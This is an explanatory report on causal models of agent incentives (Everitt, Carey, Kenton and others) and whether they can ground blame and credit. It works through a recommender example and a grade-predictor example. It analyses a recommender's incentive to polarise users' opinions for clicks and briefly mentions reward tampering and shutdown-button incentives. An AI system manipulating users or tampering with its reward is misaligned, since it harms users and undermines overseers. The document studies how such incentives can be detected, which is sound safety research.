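# Causal models of agent incentives, and how they bear on blame and credit

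## Causal models and the research programme built on them

Causal models of agent incentives are mathematical descriptions of a decision-maker and its surroundings. Researchers use them to work out which facts the decision-maker has reason to respond to and which it has reason to change. The models combine two older tools, structural causal models and influence diagrams. Structural causal models describe how variables depend on one another, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave them their standard form. Influence diagrams are charts from decision analysis that mark some variables as choices and others as goals. Since 2019, a group of researchers now called the Causal Incentives Working Group has used this combination to study AI systems, for example to ask whether a system rewarded for clicks has a reason to change its users' opinions.

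People also use causal language after the fact. Blaming someone for an outcome normally involves claiming that they did something to bring it about, and that it would not, or might not, have happened otherwise. Thanking someone involves a similar claim about something good. Causal models can express such claims too, and several researchers, mostly outside the working group, have tried to build measures of blame and credit from them. It is less clear that the models of incentives can measure blame and credit than that they can predict behaviour, and explaining why takes some technical detail.

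### Variables and equations

A structural causal model is a set of variables linked by equations. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021), the programme's central paper, takes its definition from Pearl and writes the model as a tuple ⟨𝓔, V, F, P⟩. V is the set of variables the modeller wants to explain, and 𝓔 is a set of background variables that stand for everything the modeller has left out. F contains one function for each variable in V. The function sets that variable's value from its own background variable and its parents, the other variables it depends on directly. P is a probability distribution over the background variables, which are independent of one another in this version. The functions are deterministic, so all randomness comes from the background variables. No variable may depend on itself, even indirectly. The values of the background variables therefore determine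 all the others, and the probability of an event is the total probability of the background values that produce it.

Content recommendation is one of the two examples that Everitt and colleagues use throughout their paper. The designers of a recommender want it to show posts that suit each user's interests, not to make users' clicks easier to predict by feeding them polarising material. The posts affect a user's opinions, and both affect the user's clicks. The paper does not specify equations for these effects, so the ones below are this report's own.

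- D is the post: D = 0 for a plain one, D = 1 for a polarising one.
- E is a background variable, uniform on the whole numbers from 1 to 10. It stands for how hard the user is to sway.
- O is the user's opinion. The user becomes polarised (O = 1) if E is at most 8 when D = 1, or at most 1 when D = 0. Otherwise O = 0.
- U is the probability of a click: U = 0.3 + bD + 0.4·O. In case A, b = −0.1. In case B, b = +0.1.

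A user with E = 1 therefore becomes polarised whatever the recommender shows. Users with E from 2 to 8 become polarised only if they see the polarising post, and users with E of 9 or 10 never become polarised. Polarised users click more. The constant b represents how much the post itself appeals to users, apart from its effect on their opinions. The polarising post puts users off slightly in case A and attracts them slightly in case B.

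The plain post polarises one user in ten, so its expected clicks are 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34 in both cases. The polarising post polarises eight in ten, so its expected clicks are 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.52 in case A and 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.72 in case B.

| Post | Chance of O = 1 | Expected clicks, case A | Expected clicks, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (D = 0) | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Polarising (D = 1) | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

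A recommender that maximises expected clicks will show the polarising post in both cases, even though in case A users like that post less.

The list has no equation for D. The recommender's policy, the rule by which it picks a post, supplies that equation. A causal influence diagram differs from a plain causal graph because it leaves a gap of this kind for an agent to fill. Its nodes are divided into decisions, utilities and ordinary variables.

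### Interventions

Pearl sorts the questions that a causal model can answer into a hierarchy of three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Carey's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), explains the hierarchy with a sprinkler and a lawn, but the recommender can also illustrate it. Suppose the recommender picks posts by tossing a fair coin. Out of 100 users, about 50 see the polarising post and 40 of those become polarised; the other 50 see the plain post and 5 become polarised. The probability that a polarised user saw the polarising post is then 40/45, or about 89 per cent. This is an association, and it can be calculated from the records alone.

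Now suppose that a persuasive relative polarises the user instead. The chance that the recommender showed this user the polarising post is still 50 per cent, because changing someone's opinion does not affect the coin. Setting a variable from outside like this is an intervention, written do(O = 1). It replaces the equation for O with the constant O = 1 and leaves every other equation, and the distribution of the background variables, unchanged. The modeller cannot get this answer from the records alone and has to know which way the arrow runs, because the records would look the same if opinions had caused posts.

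Variables in the altered model carry a subscript. O₁ is the user's opinion when someone sets D to 1, and O₀ is the opinion when someone sets D to 0. A soft intervention is milder and replaces an equation with another equation instead of a constant. For example, an editor might tone down the polarising posts so that they sway only users with E at most 4. In case A, the recommender would still choose these posts, but only narrowly, at 0.36 expected clicks against 0.34.

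### Counterfactuals

One particular user saw the polarising post and became polarised. Would she have become polarised if the recommender had shown her the plain post?

Her reaction rules out E = 9 and E = 10, and a counterfactual takes this into account. The calculation first updates the distribution of the background variable to fit what happened, which leaves E uniform on 1 to 8. It then intervenes to set D = 0 and works the equations forward. Only E = 1 gives O = 1, so the answer is 1/8, or 12.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the plain post in general. The modeller keeps chance out of the equations so that the actual and imagined courses of events share the same E, which holds the user fixed while the post changes.

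The 10 and 12.5 per cent figures are close, but they rest on very different evidence. Suppose a rival model is identical except that the plain post polarises the user with E = 10, perhaps a contrarian infuriated by moderate opinions, instead of the user with E = 1. The plain post still polarises 10 per cent of users and the polarising post 80 per cent, so every experiment with posts gives the same results. But for the woman who saw the polarising post and became polarised, the chance that the plain post would also have polarised her is now zero. Carey uses his lawn to make the same point, that models can agree about all interventions and still disagree about counterfactuals. More data will not settle which model is right, because nobody can show one user only the plain post and only the polarising post on the same occasion.

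He calls such questions "cross-world" queries because they combine interventions that contradict each other. He also reports the standing criticism that answering them requires assumptions no experiment could test, even in principle. Causal definitions of harm and of blame both involve queries of this kind. Experiments can often at least bound the answer. In the recommender, the 80 and 10 per cent figures imply that between 70 and 80 per cent of users would be polarised by the polarising post but not by the plain one. The original model puts this share at 70 per cent and the rival puts it at 80. The bounds are much wider when the effect is weaker. If the rates were 50 and 40 per cent, the share could be anything from 10 to 50 per cent.

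### Nested counterfactuals

The programme also uses interventions whose value is itself a counterfactual. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) introduce the idea in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* with the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. Doing so affects the students' test results both directly and through attendance. To isolate the effect through attendance, the researchers ask how the students would do if the lecture stayed offline but was attended by exactly the students who would have come had it been online.

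For the recommender, the corresponding question is how many clicks the polarising post would get if users had the opinions they would have had after seeing the plain post. D stays at 1, and O takes the value O₀. This quantity is written as U with the subscript O₀. Computing it for a given background setting means finding O₀ in that setting, fixing O at that value, and then computing U. A user with E = 5 who sees the polarising post in case A clicks with probability 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.6. The plain post would have left that user unpolarised, so the nested value is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

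Averaged over all ten values of E, the nested figure is 0.24 in case A and 0.44 in case B. Both are 0.28 below the polarising post's real score, so the change in opinions adds 0.28 to that score. In case A, 0.24 is less than the plain post's 0.34, so the polarising post would be a bad choice without its effect on opinions. In case B, 0.44 is more than 0.34, so the recommender would show the polarising post even without that effect. The two recommenders behave identically but for different reasons, and a definition of intention ought to distinguish them.

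### From decision analysis to AI systems

Decision analysts began drawing influence diagrams in the 1970s to help people make better decisions. Everitt and colleagues say they invert this perspective. They assume that a machine learning system will end up with a policy that serves its objective, and use the diagram to predict what that policy will be like.

The idea goes back to 2019. Carey recalls in his acknowledgements that he and Tom Everitt talked that year at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute about what Pearl's models might offer AI safety. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gave every arrow in an influence diagram a causal meaning and showed how to use the graph to identify which variables an agent could gain from observing and which from controlling. Its models attached probabilities, rather than equations, to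 the arrows.

In the 2020 preprint on the lecturer, Carey and colleagues pointed out that under the earlier definition a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if none of its available moves could have that effect. The definition counted variables that would be useful to control, whether or not the agent could control them. To fix this, they needed to express what a decision achieves through a given variable. That is a nested counterfactual, so they replaced the probabilities with structural equations. The statistician Philip Dawid had proposed the same kind of model in 2002 under another name. *Agent Incentives* merged the two preprints in 2021, and the Causal Incentives Working Group now marks both as superseded on its website.

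The Causal Incentives Working Group dates from late 2020. According to FHI, the Oxford institute, Carey and Everitt founded it while Everitt was at DeepMind. Its first four papers, also according to FHI, covered incentives, learning systems whose actions a user overrides, games with several agents, and reward tampering, in which a system interferes with its own reward. In July 2023, Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) taught a tutorial, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Their slides listed thirteen group members at seven institutions. The group's companion series of five posts on the AI Alignment Forum, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, covered much of the same ground for a wider audience.

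Carey has since become a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Everitt's Bluesky profile describes him as a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who leads the group. Some of the newer work starts from the agent's own picture of the world instead of a graph drawn by the researcher. Bellot, Richens and Everitt, in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), assume that a structural causal model can represent an AI system's beliefs about its environment, and derive limits on how much an observer can infer about the system's future choices. Other researchers have also taken up the framework. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) builds on it and credits it with accounts of reward tampering and of recommenders that polarise their users' politics, and with formal definitions of honesty, deception and manipulation,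 but does not include blame in that list.

### The tree of causality

Near the start of the 2023 tutorial, Carey and colleagues showed a slide they called the "tree of causality", which pictured the concepts they think depend on cause and effect. It has seventeen entries besides causality itself. Most are topics on which the group has published, including fairness, intent, harm, deception, agency and generalisation. Two other entries are blame and gratitude.

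The tutorial's outline gives neither blame nor credit its own part. Its parts cover fairness, unethical influence, human control, the nature of agents, multi-agent systems and generalisation. A closing slide that sorts the group's research puts harm, deception, fairness, agency and corrigibility (roughly, an AI system's willingness to accept correction) under modelling ethics. The forum series comes closest in its opening post, where Everitt, Hammond and colleagues remark that intent matters when people ascribe legal and moral responsibility, but do not say how responsibility would follow from intent. Formal definitions of blame already existed, and Carey cites one that Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern published in 2004. He hopes that incentive concepts might one day serve legal or ethical analysis, but his thesis does not attempt a theory of blame.

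The group built its models for prediction, though the causes, counterfactuals and intentions in them could supply some of the parts of an account of blame. In the forum post on incentives, Everitt, Fox and colleagues recommend the models as a way to foresee what a system will do without fully understanding its inner workings, and Carey and colleagues need only assume that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a different framework, classes the whole analysis as descriptive. Much of the analysis also uses only the shape of the graph, and Everitt and colleagues concede that results of that kind cannot compare the strength of two incentives. This matters because blame and gratitude, as people ordinarily use the words, come in degrees.

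Looking back at a single occasion also raises problems that do not matter for a forecast. Suppose that two users, one with E = 1 and one with E = 5, both saw the polarising post and became polarised. The recommender had the same incentive and information each time, but only the user with E = 5 would have stayed unpolarised with the plain post. If blame depends on what an action caused, the recommender is to blame only for polarising that user. If blame depends on what the agent could have expected beforehand, the two cases are alike, because the recommender could not observe E. The degree of blameworthiness that Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed in 2018 takes the second view. It measures how far an action raised the probability of the outcome, with an allowance for how burdensome the alternative would have been. The equations can be used to calculate blame on either view, but they do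 not settle which is right. Whether models built to predict what agents will do can also be used to judge what they have done depends on what counts as an agent in the models.

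## How a causal graph represents an agent

The modeller specifies the agent in a causal influence diagram by drawing a graph of causes and effects, marking one node as a decision and another as a utility, and assuming that something will choose the decision to make the utility large. Later work tried to replace the modeller's judgement with an experiment. This matters for blame as well as prediction, because someone using a graph with the decision in the wrong place is likely to put the blame there too.

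### The diagram and its missing equation

In the diagrams that Everitt and colleagues define, the arrows never form a loop and none leaves a utility node. An arrow into a decision is an information link, which means the agent can see the variable at the arrow's start when it chooses. Any other arrow means that one variable directly affects another.

In the recommender's diagram, a square stands for the post D, a circle for the user's opinion O and a diamond for the click probability U. Arrows run from D to O, from D to U and from O to U. No arrow enters D, because this recommender has no information about the user. Everitt and colleagues draw a fuller version, in which the system also has a model of the user's original opinions and can use it when choosing a post.

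A structural causal influence model ⟨𝒢, 𝓔, F, P⟩ adds numbers to the graph 𝒢. 𝓔 and P are the same as in a structural causal model, and F contains a function for every variable except the decision. The agent's policy is the missing function. It can depend on whatever the agent observes and, if the agent randomises, on a background variable. Adding the policy to F produces an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and counterfactuals work as usual. An optimal policy maximises the expected total of the utility nodes.

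When the recommender has nothing to observe, its policy is a single number, the probability of showing the polarising post. We can add a node S for whether the user is steadfast, meaning that neither post would polarise her, and a node H for her reading history, which the recommender can see. Two users in ten are steadfast (those with E = 9 or 10), and we assume that H reveals perfectly which ones they are. In case A, a steadfast user clicks on the plain post with probability 0.3 and on the polarising one with probability 0.2. The best policy therefore shows her the plain post and everyone else the polarising one, which raises expected clicks from 0.52 to 0.54. In case B, she clicks on the plain post with probability 0.3 and on the polarising one with probability 0.4, so the best policy is still to show everyone the polarising post.

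### Why every arrow has to be causal

The arrow between S and H could run in either direction, since steadfast people may choose to read widely, or reading widely may make people steadfast. Both diagrams fit the same records and lead to the same best policy in case A, so someone who only wanted to advise the recommender would not need to know which diagram is right.

Whether S causes H or H causes S does matter to someone asking what the recommender responds to. Suppose a course in critical thinking makes an easily swayed user steadfast. If S causes H, her reading history changes, and the recommender responds by showing her the plain post. If H causes S, her reading history stays the same, and the recommender keeps showing her the polarising post.

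According to Everitt and colleagues, the closest older model supports counterfactuals only about the consequences of a decision. But a response incentive depends on whether changing some earlier fact would change the decision, so they require every arrow in the diagram to be causal. Their results about which observations would be useful to an agent hold without this requirement.

### What makes something an agent

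Nothing so far prevents a modeller from marking a rock as a decision-maker. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper's example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow as well as a device built for the job, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

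Laurent Orseau and colleagues had earlier proposed checking whether assuming a goal allows a shorter description of what a system does. Kenton and colleagues object that this test could count the rock as an agent, because the test considers only actual behaviour.

The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse heads left or right, but the floor is icy and it ends up on the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left with probability 0.3. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has a chance to find out, it will head left instead. It would also switch if the ice usually carried it the wrong way. A clockwork mouse that always ran to the right would not switch in either case,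 though it would behave just like the real mouse under the original conditions.

### Mechanism variables

To express this in a graph, Kenton and colleagues pair every ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, written with a tilde, that represents the rule producing it. In the recommender, Õ is the rule by which posts change opinions, Ũ is the formula for clicks, and D̃ is the policy. Each mechanism variable points to its own ordinary variable, and mechanism variables can also point to each other. An arrow from Õ to D̃ means that a change in how posts affect opinions would change the recommender's policy. Agents violate the common assumption in causal modelling that mechanism variables have no arrows between them. Modellers make this assumption because altering one physical process usually leaves the others alone.

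To distinguish an intervention on a mechanism from one on an ordinary variable, Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining a game that repeats many times. The intervention on a mechanism applies in every round, so a learner can adjust to it. The intervention on an ordinary variable happens in one round, after learning has settled, so the learner has no chance to adjust.

Suppose an editor tones down the polarising posts so much that they sway only users with E = 1, who would have become polarised anyway. In case A, such a post gets 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.24 expected clicks, against 0.34 for the plain one. If the editor does this once, unannounced, the recommender shows the polarising post regardless. If the editor makes the change permanent and the recommender is still learning, it will switch to the plain post.

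### Finding the decision and the utility

In the experimental procedure, the experimenter first builds the graph and then works out the labels. The procedure assumes that the experimenter can measure and set every variable and every mechanism.

1. Pick two nodes, hold all the others fixed, and change one of them. If the other responds, draw an arrow to it. Do this for every pair, in both directions.
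2. Take each arrow between mechanisms, say from W̃ to Ṽ. Make everything that W directly affects stop depending on it, and check whether Ṽ still responds to W̃. If it does, W matters to the system for its own sake.
3. Restore those links, then make everything that V directly affects stop depending on V. If Ṽ no longer responds to W̃, it was responding because of what V brings about. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow "terminal" if it survives step 2 and disappears in step 3.
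4. For each terminal arrow from W̃ to Ṽ, label W a utility and V a decision. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

In the recommender, arrows run into D̃ from both Ũ and Õ. If users began clicking only on plain posts, the recommender would show plain posts, so its policy responds to Ũ. The arrow from Ũ is terminal. U affects no other variable, so step 2 leaves the arrow in place, and the recommender would have no incentive to respond if the choice of post affected neither opinions nor clicks. The arrow from Õ is not terminal, because once clicks stop depending on opinions, the recommender has no incentive to respond to how posts affect opinions. The procedure therefore labels D a decision and U a utility, and leaves O as an ordinary variable that the recommender has an incentive to change only as a means of getting clicks.

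The procedure gives the same labels in case A and case B. In case B, toning down the posts would not change the policy, because the polarising post would still win by 0.44 to 0.34. But the procedure checks whether any change would make a difference, and a different one would. If the plain post polarised eight users in ten and the polarising post only one in ten, the plain post would win by 0.62 to 0.44. The procedure can therefore show that the recommender would take opinions into account in some circumstances, but not that opinions explain what it actually did.

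Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. Some are demanding, such as the assumption that every agent chooses optimally under every altered set of rules. Another is that no two agents share a goal. In an assistance game, a robot helps a person whose preferences it cannot observe directly. Because both act to satisfy those preferences, the procedure assigns all the decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues hope that later work can fix this, but for now anyone dividing blame between the person and the robot would have to tell them apart by other means.

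### Thermostats and finished training

If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent under the definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They take the same view of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The training process adapts to changes in what actions do, but the policy it produces usually doesn't because it is frozen after training.

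A recommender that had finished training in case A would therefore keep showing the toned-down posts and get 0.24 expected clicks instead of 0.34. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) had already described the utility of a frozen system as "a kind of fiction". The system no longer receives rewards, but it acts as if it were still pursuing the ones it had in training, so a modeller can still use them to predict its behaviour. The toned-down posts suggest that these predictions become unreliable if the world changes after training.

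The frozen policy polarised the user, but the agent, as defined, also includes the training process and, if the thermostat is a guide, the people who set it up. The definition does not settle how to divide the blame among them. Some frozen systems might qualify as agents by themselves. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people usually adapt when told that their actions will have different consequences, and a frozen system that could read such a message and act on it would seem to pass the same test.

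### The modeller's choice of variables

Whether a node counts as a decision also depends on which other nodes are in the graph. Kenton and colleagues raise this problem themselves, using a thermometer. A blueprint B determines what thermometer T the factory makes, and T determines whether the reading C is correct. If people measured temperature on a different scale, the designer would have drawn a different blueprint. A modeller who includes all three variables will therefore find that B is a decision and C is a utility. Leaving out B makes T the decision, while leaving out C instead makes T the utility.

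Kenton and colleagues reply that these results do not conflict. A choice of variables is a frame for looking at a system, and "decision" and "utility" have meaning only within a frame. Even the mechanism of T depends on the frame. If the graph includes the blueprint, the mechanism is the rule that turns blueprints into thermometers. If the graph leaves it out, the mechanism is the overall distribution of thermometers, which already reflects the designer's choices. It is also natural to say that someone decided to make this kind of thermometer. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables they know how to measure and set, but this still leaves a good deal of freedom.

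The reply seems adequate for prediction, because each graph correctly describes how its variables would respond to changes. It is less reassuring for blame, since a modeller who leaves out the designers will find a decision in the product, and nothing in the procedure will reveal the omission.

Modelling choices can also change what a graph implies about incentives. In an actor-critic system, a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor uses those estimates to choose actions. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in 2019 that one could reasonably draw the critic as the only agent. That diagram wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings. The procedure for identifying agents finds two, so the single-agent definition of that incentive does not apply. A coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent correctly shows the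 incentive.

Even with suitable variables, the ordinary diagram can fail to show that a recommender is adapting to its influence on users. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks, based on a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions would bring no reward. Kenton and colleagues point out that if engineers fitted the predictor to past clicks, a change in how people react to posts would change the predictor, and therefore the recommender's policy. The recommender would then still be adapting to its influence on users. Everitt and colleagues had warned in their text that the predictions must not include the effects of changed opinions, but their graph does not show this condition. Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentives read off a graph are reliable only if no mechanism other than a decision's has incoming arrows.

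### Several agents

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends the diagrams to several agents. In a causal game, each decision and each utility belongs to a particular agent. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced a similar multi-agent diagram in 2003, but its arrows did not all have to be causal.

When a graph contains several agents, one agent's best policy may depend on another's, so the modeller has to specify how the agents choose. Hammond and colleagues do this with rationality relations, which give the policies an agent might adopt in response to the rules of the game and the other agents' policies. If each agent has one decision and always chooses a best response, the combinations of policies that satisfy these relations are the Nash equilibria, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. A game can have several equilibria,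 so a causal question about it can have several answers.

Counterfactuals need a further assumption when agents randomise. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to decide what to do, and we ask what it would have done if it had observed something different. Many sets of equations give the same probabilities but different answers to this question. Hammond and colleagues assume the random choices are independent, so how the coin fell in one situation gives no information about how it would have fallen in another.

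With several agents, the effect of an intervention also depends on which agents know about it. In their 2023 tutorial, Carey and colleagues describe a learning agent that receives feedback from a human and a helper agent. Someone modifies the helper so that it always approves. If the learning agent does not know this, it keeps the policy it chose when the helper might still have objected. This is a post-policy intervention, written do(Dᴴ = always approve). If the learning agent knows, it can choose a new policy and may behave worse because the helper will never complain. This is a pre-policy intervention, written do(πᴴ = always approve). It acts on the helper's mechanism variable, so its effects can reach the other agents' policies.

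Hammond and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. She decides whether to go to university, and then a firm that can see only her education decides whether to hire her. She gains 5 if she gets the job, and she loses 1 by going to university if she is hard-working or 2 if she is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

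Now suppose someone forces her to go to university without the firm's knowledge. If the firm's policy is to hire graduates, her expected payoff is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. But in other equilibria no worker goes to university and the firm would reject any graduate, so she gets −1.5. If the firm had known in advance that every worker would go, it would have realised that it could infer nothing about them from a degree. Its expected payoff would be 0.5 from hiring her and −0.5 from rejecting her, so it would be sure to hire her, and her expected payoff would be 3.5.

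Someone who blames the helper for approving one bad piece of work is asking a post-policy question, namely what would have happened if it had objected that time and the learning agent's policy had stayed the same. Blaming the helper for being known to approve everything raises a pre-policy question. The helper may have made a difference in one of these senses but not the other.

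## Four kinds of incentive and how to read them off a graph

Once a diagram has its decision and utility in the right places, an analyst can examine any other variable using the four concepts in Everitt and colleagues' framework. A variable has value of information if being able to observe it would help the agent do better, and value of control if being able to set it would. There is a response incentive if the agent's choice depends on the variable, and an instrumental control incentive if the agent gains or loses anything by affecting the variable through its choice. Decision analysts defined value of information in 1966 and value of control in 1986, and the other two concepts are new. Applying the definitions requires the model's equations, but each concept also has a test that uses only the arrows.

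### The grade predictor

The tests are easiest to follow on the other example that Everitt and colleagues use throughout their paper. A university predicts the grades of its applicants with a model that sees each applicant's gender and high school. The university wants accurate predictions, but it does not want the model to treat people differently because of their race or gender. In this imagined population, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education, which determines the university grade. Gender affects none of these. The decision is the predicted grade and the utility is its accuracy, so the arrows are:

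- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade → accuracy
- gender → predicted grade

The paper gives no numbers for this graph, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose grades are either high or low and half the applicants come from each of two schools. Eighty per cent of those from the first school earn a high grade, as do 40 per cent of those from the second. The best policy is to predict "high" for the first school and "low" for the second, which is right 80 per cent of the time for the first and 60 per cent for the second, or 70 per cent overall.

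### d-separation

Two variables can carry information about each other only if a path connects them, whichever way its arrows point. What an observer already knows can open or close the path. The rule for working this out is d-separation, which Verma and Pearl published in 1988. Let Z be the set of variables whose values the observer knows. The effect of a node along the path depends on the arrows on either side of it:

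- In a chain, such as race → high school → education, the middle node closes the path if it is in Z. Once we know the school, an applicant's race tells us nothing more about her education.
- In a fork, such as predicted grade ← high school → education, the middle node also closes the path if it is in Z. Predictions and education go together across all the applicants, because both depend on the school, but not among applicants from the same school.
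- In a collider, such as grade → accuracy ← predicted grade, the middle node closes the path unless that node, or something it affects, is in Z. If we learn that a prediction of "high" was accurate, we know that the grade was high.

A path is closed if any node on it is closed or if either of its ends is in Z. If every path between X and Y is closed, Z d-separates them, and X and Y are independent given Z in every model with that graph. If some path is open, they are dependent given Z in at least one model with that graph. Carey adds that they are dependent in nearly all such models.

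### Requisite observations and the minimal reduction

An observation is requisite if it might still carry information about the utility once the agent knows its other observations and its own choice. Formally, let Paᴰ be the set of observations and Uᴰ the set of utility nodes that the decision can affect. An observation X is nonrequisite if

X ⊥ Uᴰ | (Paᴰ ∪ {D}) \ {X},

which means that the decision and the other observations d-separate X from those utility nodes.

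Gender is nonrequisite in the grade graph because both paths from it to accuracy are closed. The first runs through the predicted grade, which closes it because the agent knows what it has chosen. The second runs from gender to the predicted grade, back up to the high school, and then through education and the grade to accuracy. The predicted grade is a collider here, so knowing it leaves that part of the path open, but the agent also knows the high school, which closes the path. The high school is requisite because the agent observes nothing on the path from it through education and the grade to accuracy.

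The minimal reduction of a graph is the graph without the arrows from nonrequisite observations into the decision. In the grade graph, the only such arrow is the one from gender. Everitt and colleagues prove that some optimal policy ignores all the nonrequisite observations at once, so deleting these arrows never lowers the best score the agent can achieve.

### Value of information

An observation is material if removing it would lower the highest expected utility that any policy can reach. Value of information extends this idea to variables that the agent does not observe. A variable X has value of information if X would be material in a model with an added arrow from X to the decision. This test works only for variables that the decision does not affect, because otherwise the new arrow would complete a loop.

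Carey measures the value of information as the difference between the two maximum scores. In his example, a player scores 1 for guessing how a fair coin landed and 0 otherwise. The player's expected score is 0.5 without seeing the coin and 1 after seeing it, so seeing the coin is worth 0.5. By the same measure, knowing which users are steadfast is worth 0.02 clicks per user to the recommender in case A, and nothing in case B, where it would not change the choice of post.

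The graphical test is to add the arrow from X to the decision and check whether X is then requisite. In the grade graph, education passes because it affects the grade in ways the predictor might not be able to infer from the high school. Race fails because the high school blocks the only path from race to the grade.

### What "sound" and "complete" mean

The recommender's graph is the same in cases A and B, so no test based on the graph alone could find value of information for steadfastness in one case and not the other. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish between a model that has an incentive and a graph that admits one. A graph admits an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it. The recommender's graph admits value of information for steadfastness because the model for case A has it, even though the model for case B does not.

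A test is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive for a graph, no model with that graph has the incentive. It is complete if, whenever it does not rule out an incentive, at least one model with that graph has it. No test can improve on a sound and complete one without using the model's equations. An analyst who has only the graph can therefore rule out an incentive but cannot establish that a system has one.

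The test for value of information had been known to be sound since the late 1990s, but its completeness was harder to prove. An open path shows that the utility may depend on a variable, but knowing the variable may still not help. In case B, a steadfast user clicks on the polarising post with probability 0.4 and any other user with probability 0.8, yet the recommender would show both the same post. Everitt and colleagues say that an attempted proof by Nielsen and Jensen in 1999 left out the step showing that the information can help. They fill the gap by constructing a model in which the information changes the best decision.

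### Response incentives

An agent may be unable to obtain information that would be valuable to it. In an example from Carey and colleagues, a pilot's altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. Knowing the altitude would still help, but the pilot's decisions cannot depend on it. A response incentive concerns what the decision does depend on.

A policy responds to a variable X if changing X would sometimes change the decision. Formally, Dₓ(ε) ≠ D(ε) for some intervention do(X = x) and some setting ε of the background variables. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from X to the decision.

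An agent can have a response incentive on X without observing X. In the grade graph, the path from race through the high school to the predicted grade remains in the minimal reduction, so the graph admits a response incentive on race. Deleting the arrow removes the only path from gender to the decision, so the graph rules out a response incentive on gender, even though gender is an input to the predictor and race is not. Carey and colleagues return to the lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. She has a response incentive on the number of graduate students in the class, which she knows and which affects attendance. She has none on student illness, which she cannot know in advance, or on the reviews of her latest paper, which she knows but has no use for.

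The soundness proof uses an optimal policy that ignores nonrequisite observations. If X can reach the decision only through those observations, this policy does not respond to changes in X, so not every optimal policy responds to X. Completeness requires only one example of a model in which every optimal policy must respond, and Everitt and colleagues construct a very artificial one. Applied to the grade graph, their construction normally gives race the value 1, and gives the high school the value of race multiplied by a fair random sign, either +1 or −1. Education and the grade copy the school, and the utility is the grade multiplied by the prediction. The optimal policy copies the school, for a utility of 1. If someone sets race to 0, the school also becomes 0 and no longer reveals the sign, so the predictor can no longer choose +1 and −1 in exactly the same cases as before.

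Whether a response incentive is desirable depends on the variable. Designers would want an AI system to have one on its shutdown button, but usually not on a person's race.

### Counterfactual fairness

Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. In the version that Everitt and colleagues use, a policy π is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute A if

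Pr(Dₐ′ = d | paᴰ, a) = Pr(D = d | paᴰ, a)

for every decision d, every pair of values a and a′, and every set of observations paᴰ that can occur together with a. Dₐ′ is the decision that the policy would have made if A had been a′.

In the numerical example, suppose there are equal numbers of applicants from two racial groups. Nine in ten of the first group attend the first school, and nine in ten of the second group attend the second. Consider the applicants in the first group who attend the first school and receive a prediction of "high". If their race had been different, at least eight in nine of them would have attended the second school and received a prediction of "low", though the probabilities do not determine the exact share. The policy is therefore counterfactually unfair, although it never uses race directly.

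Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. The proof must cover randomised policies, which might be fair on average and still respond to the attribute in particular cases. If an optimal policy is fair, the set of decisions it might make does not change with the attribute. Always choosing the first decision in that set, in some fixed order, gives a policy that is also optimal and does not respond to the attribute.

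The theorem is more specific than Kusner and colleagues' earlier graphical test, under which a policy can be unfair with respect to an attribute only if a directed path leads from the attribute to the decision. Both race and gender have such a path in the grade graph, so a badly chosen policy could be unfair with respect to either. But only race can have a response incentive, so pursuing accuracy can require unfairness only with respect to race.

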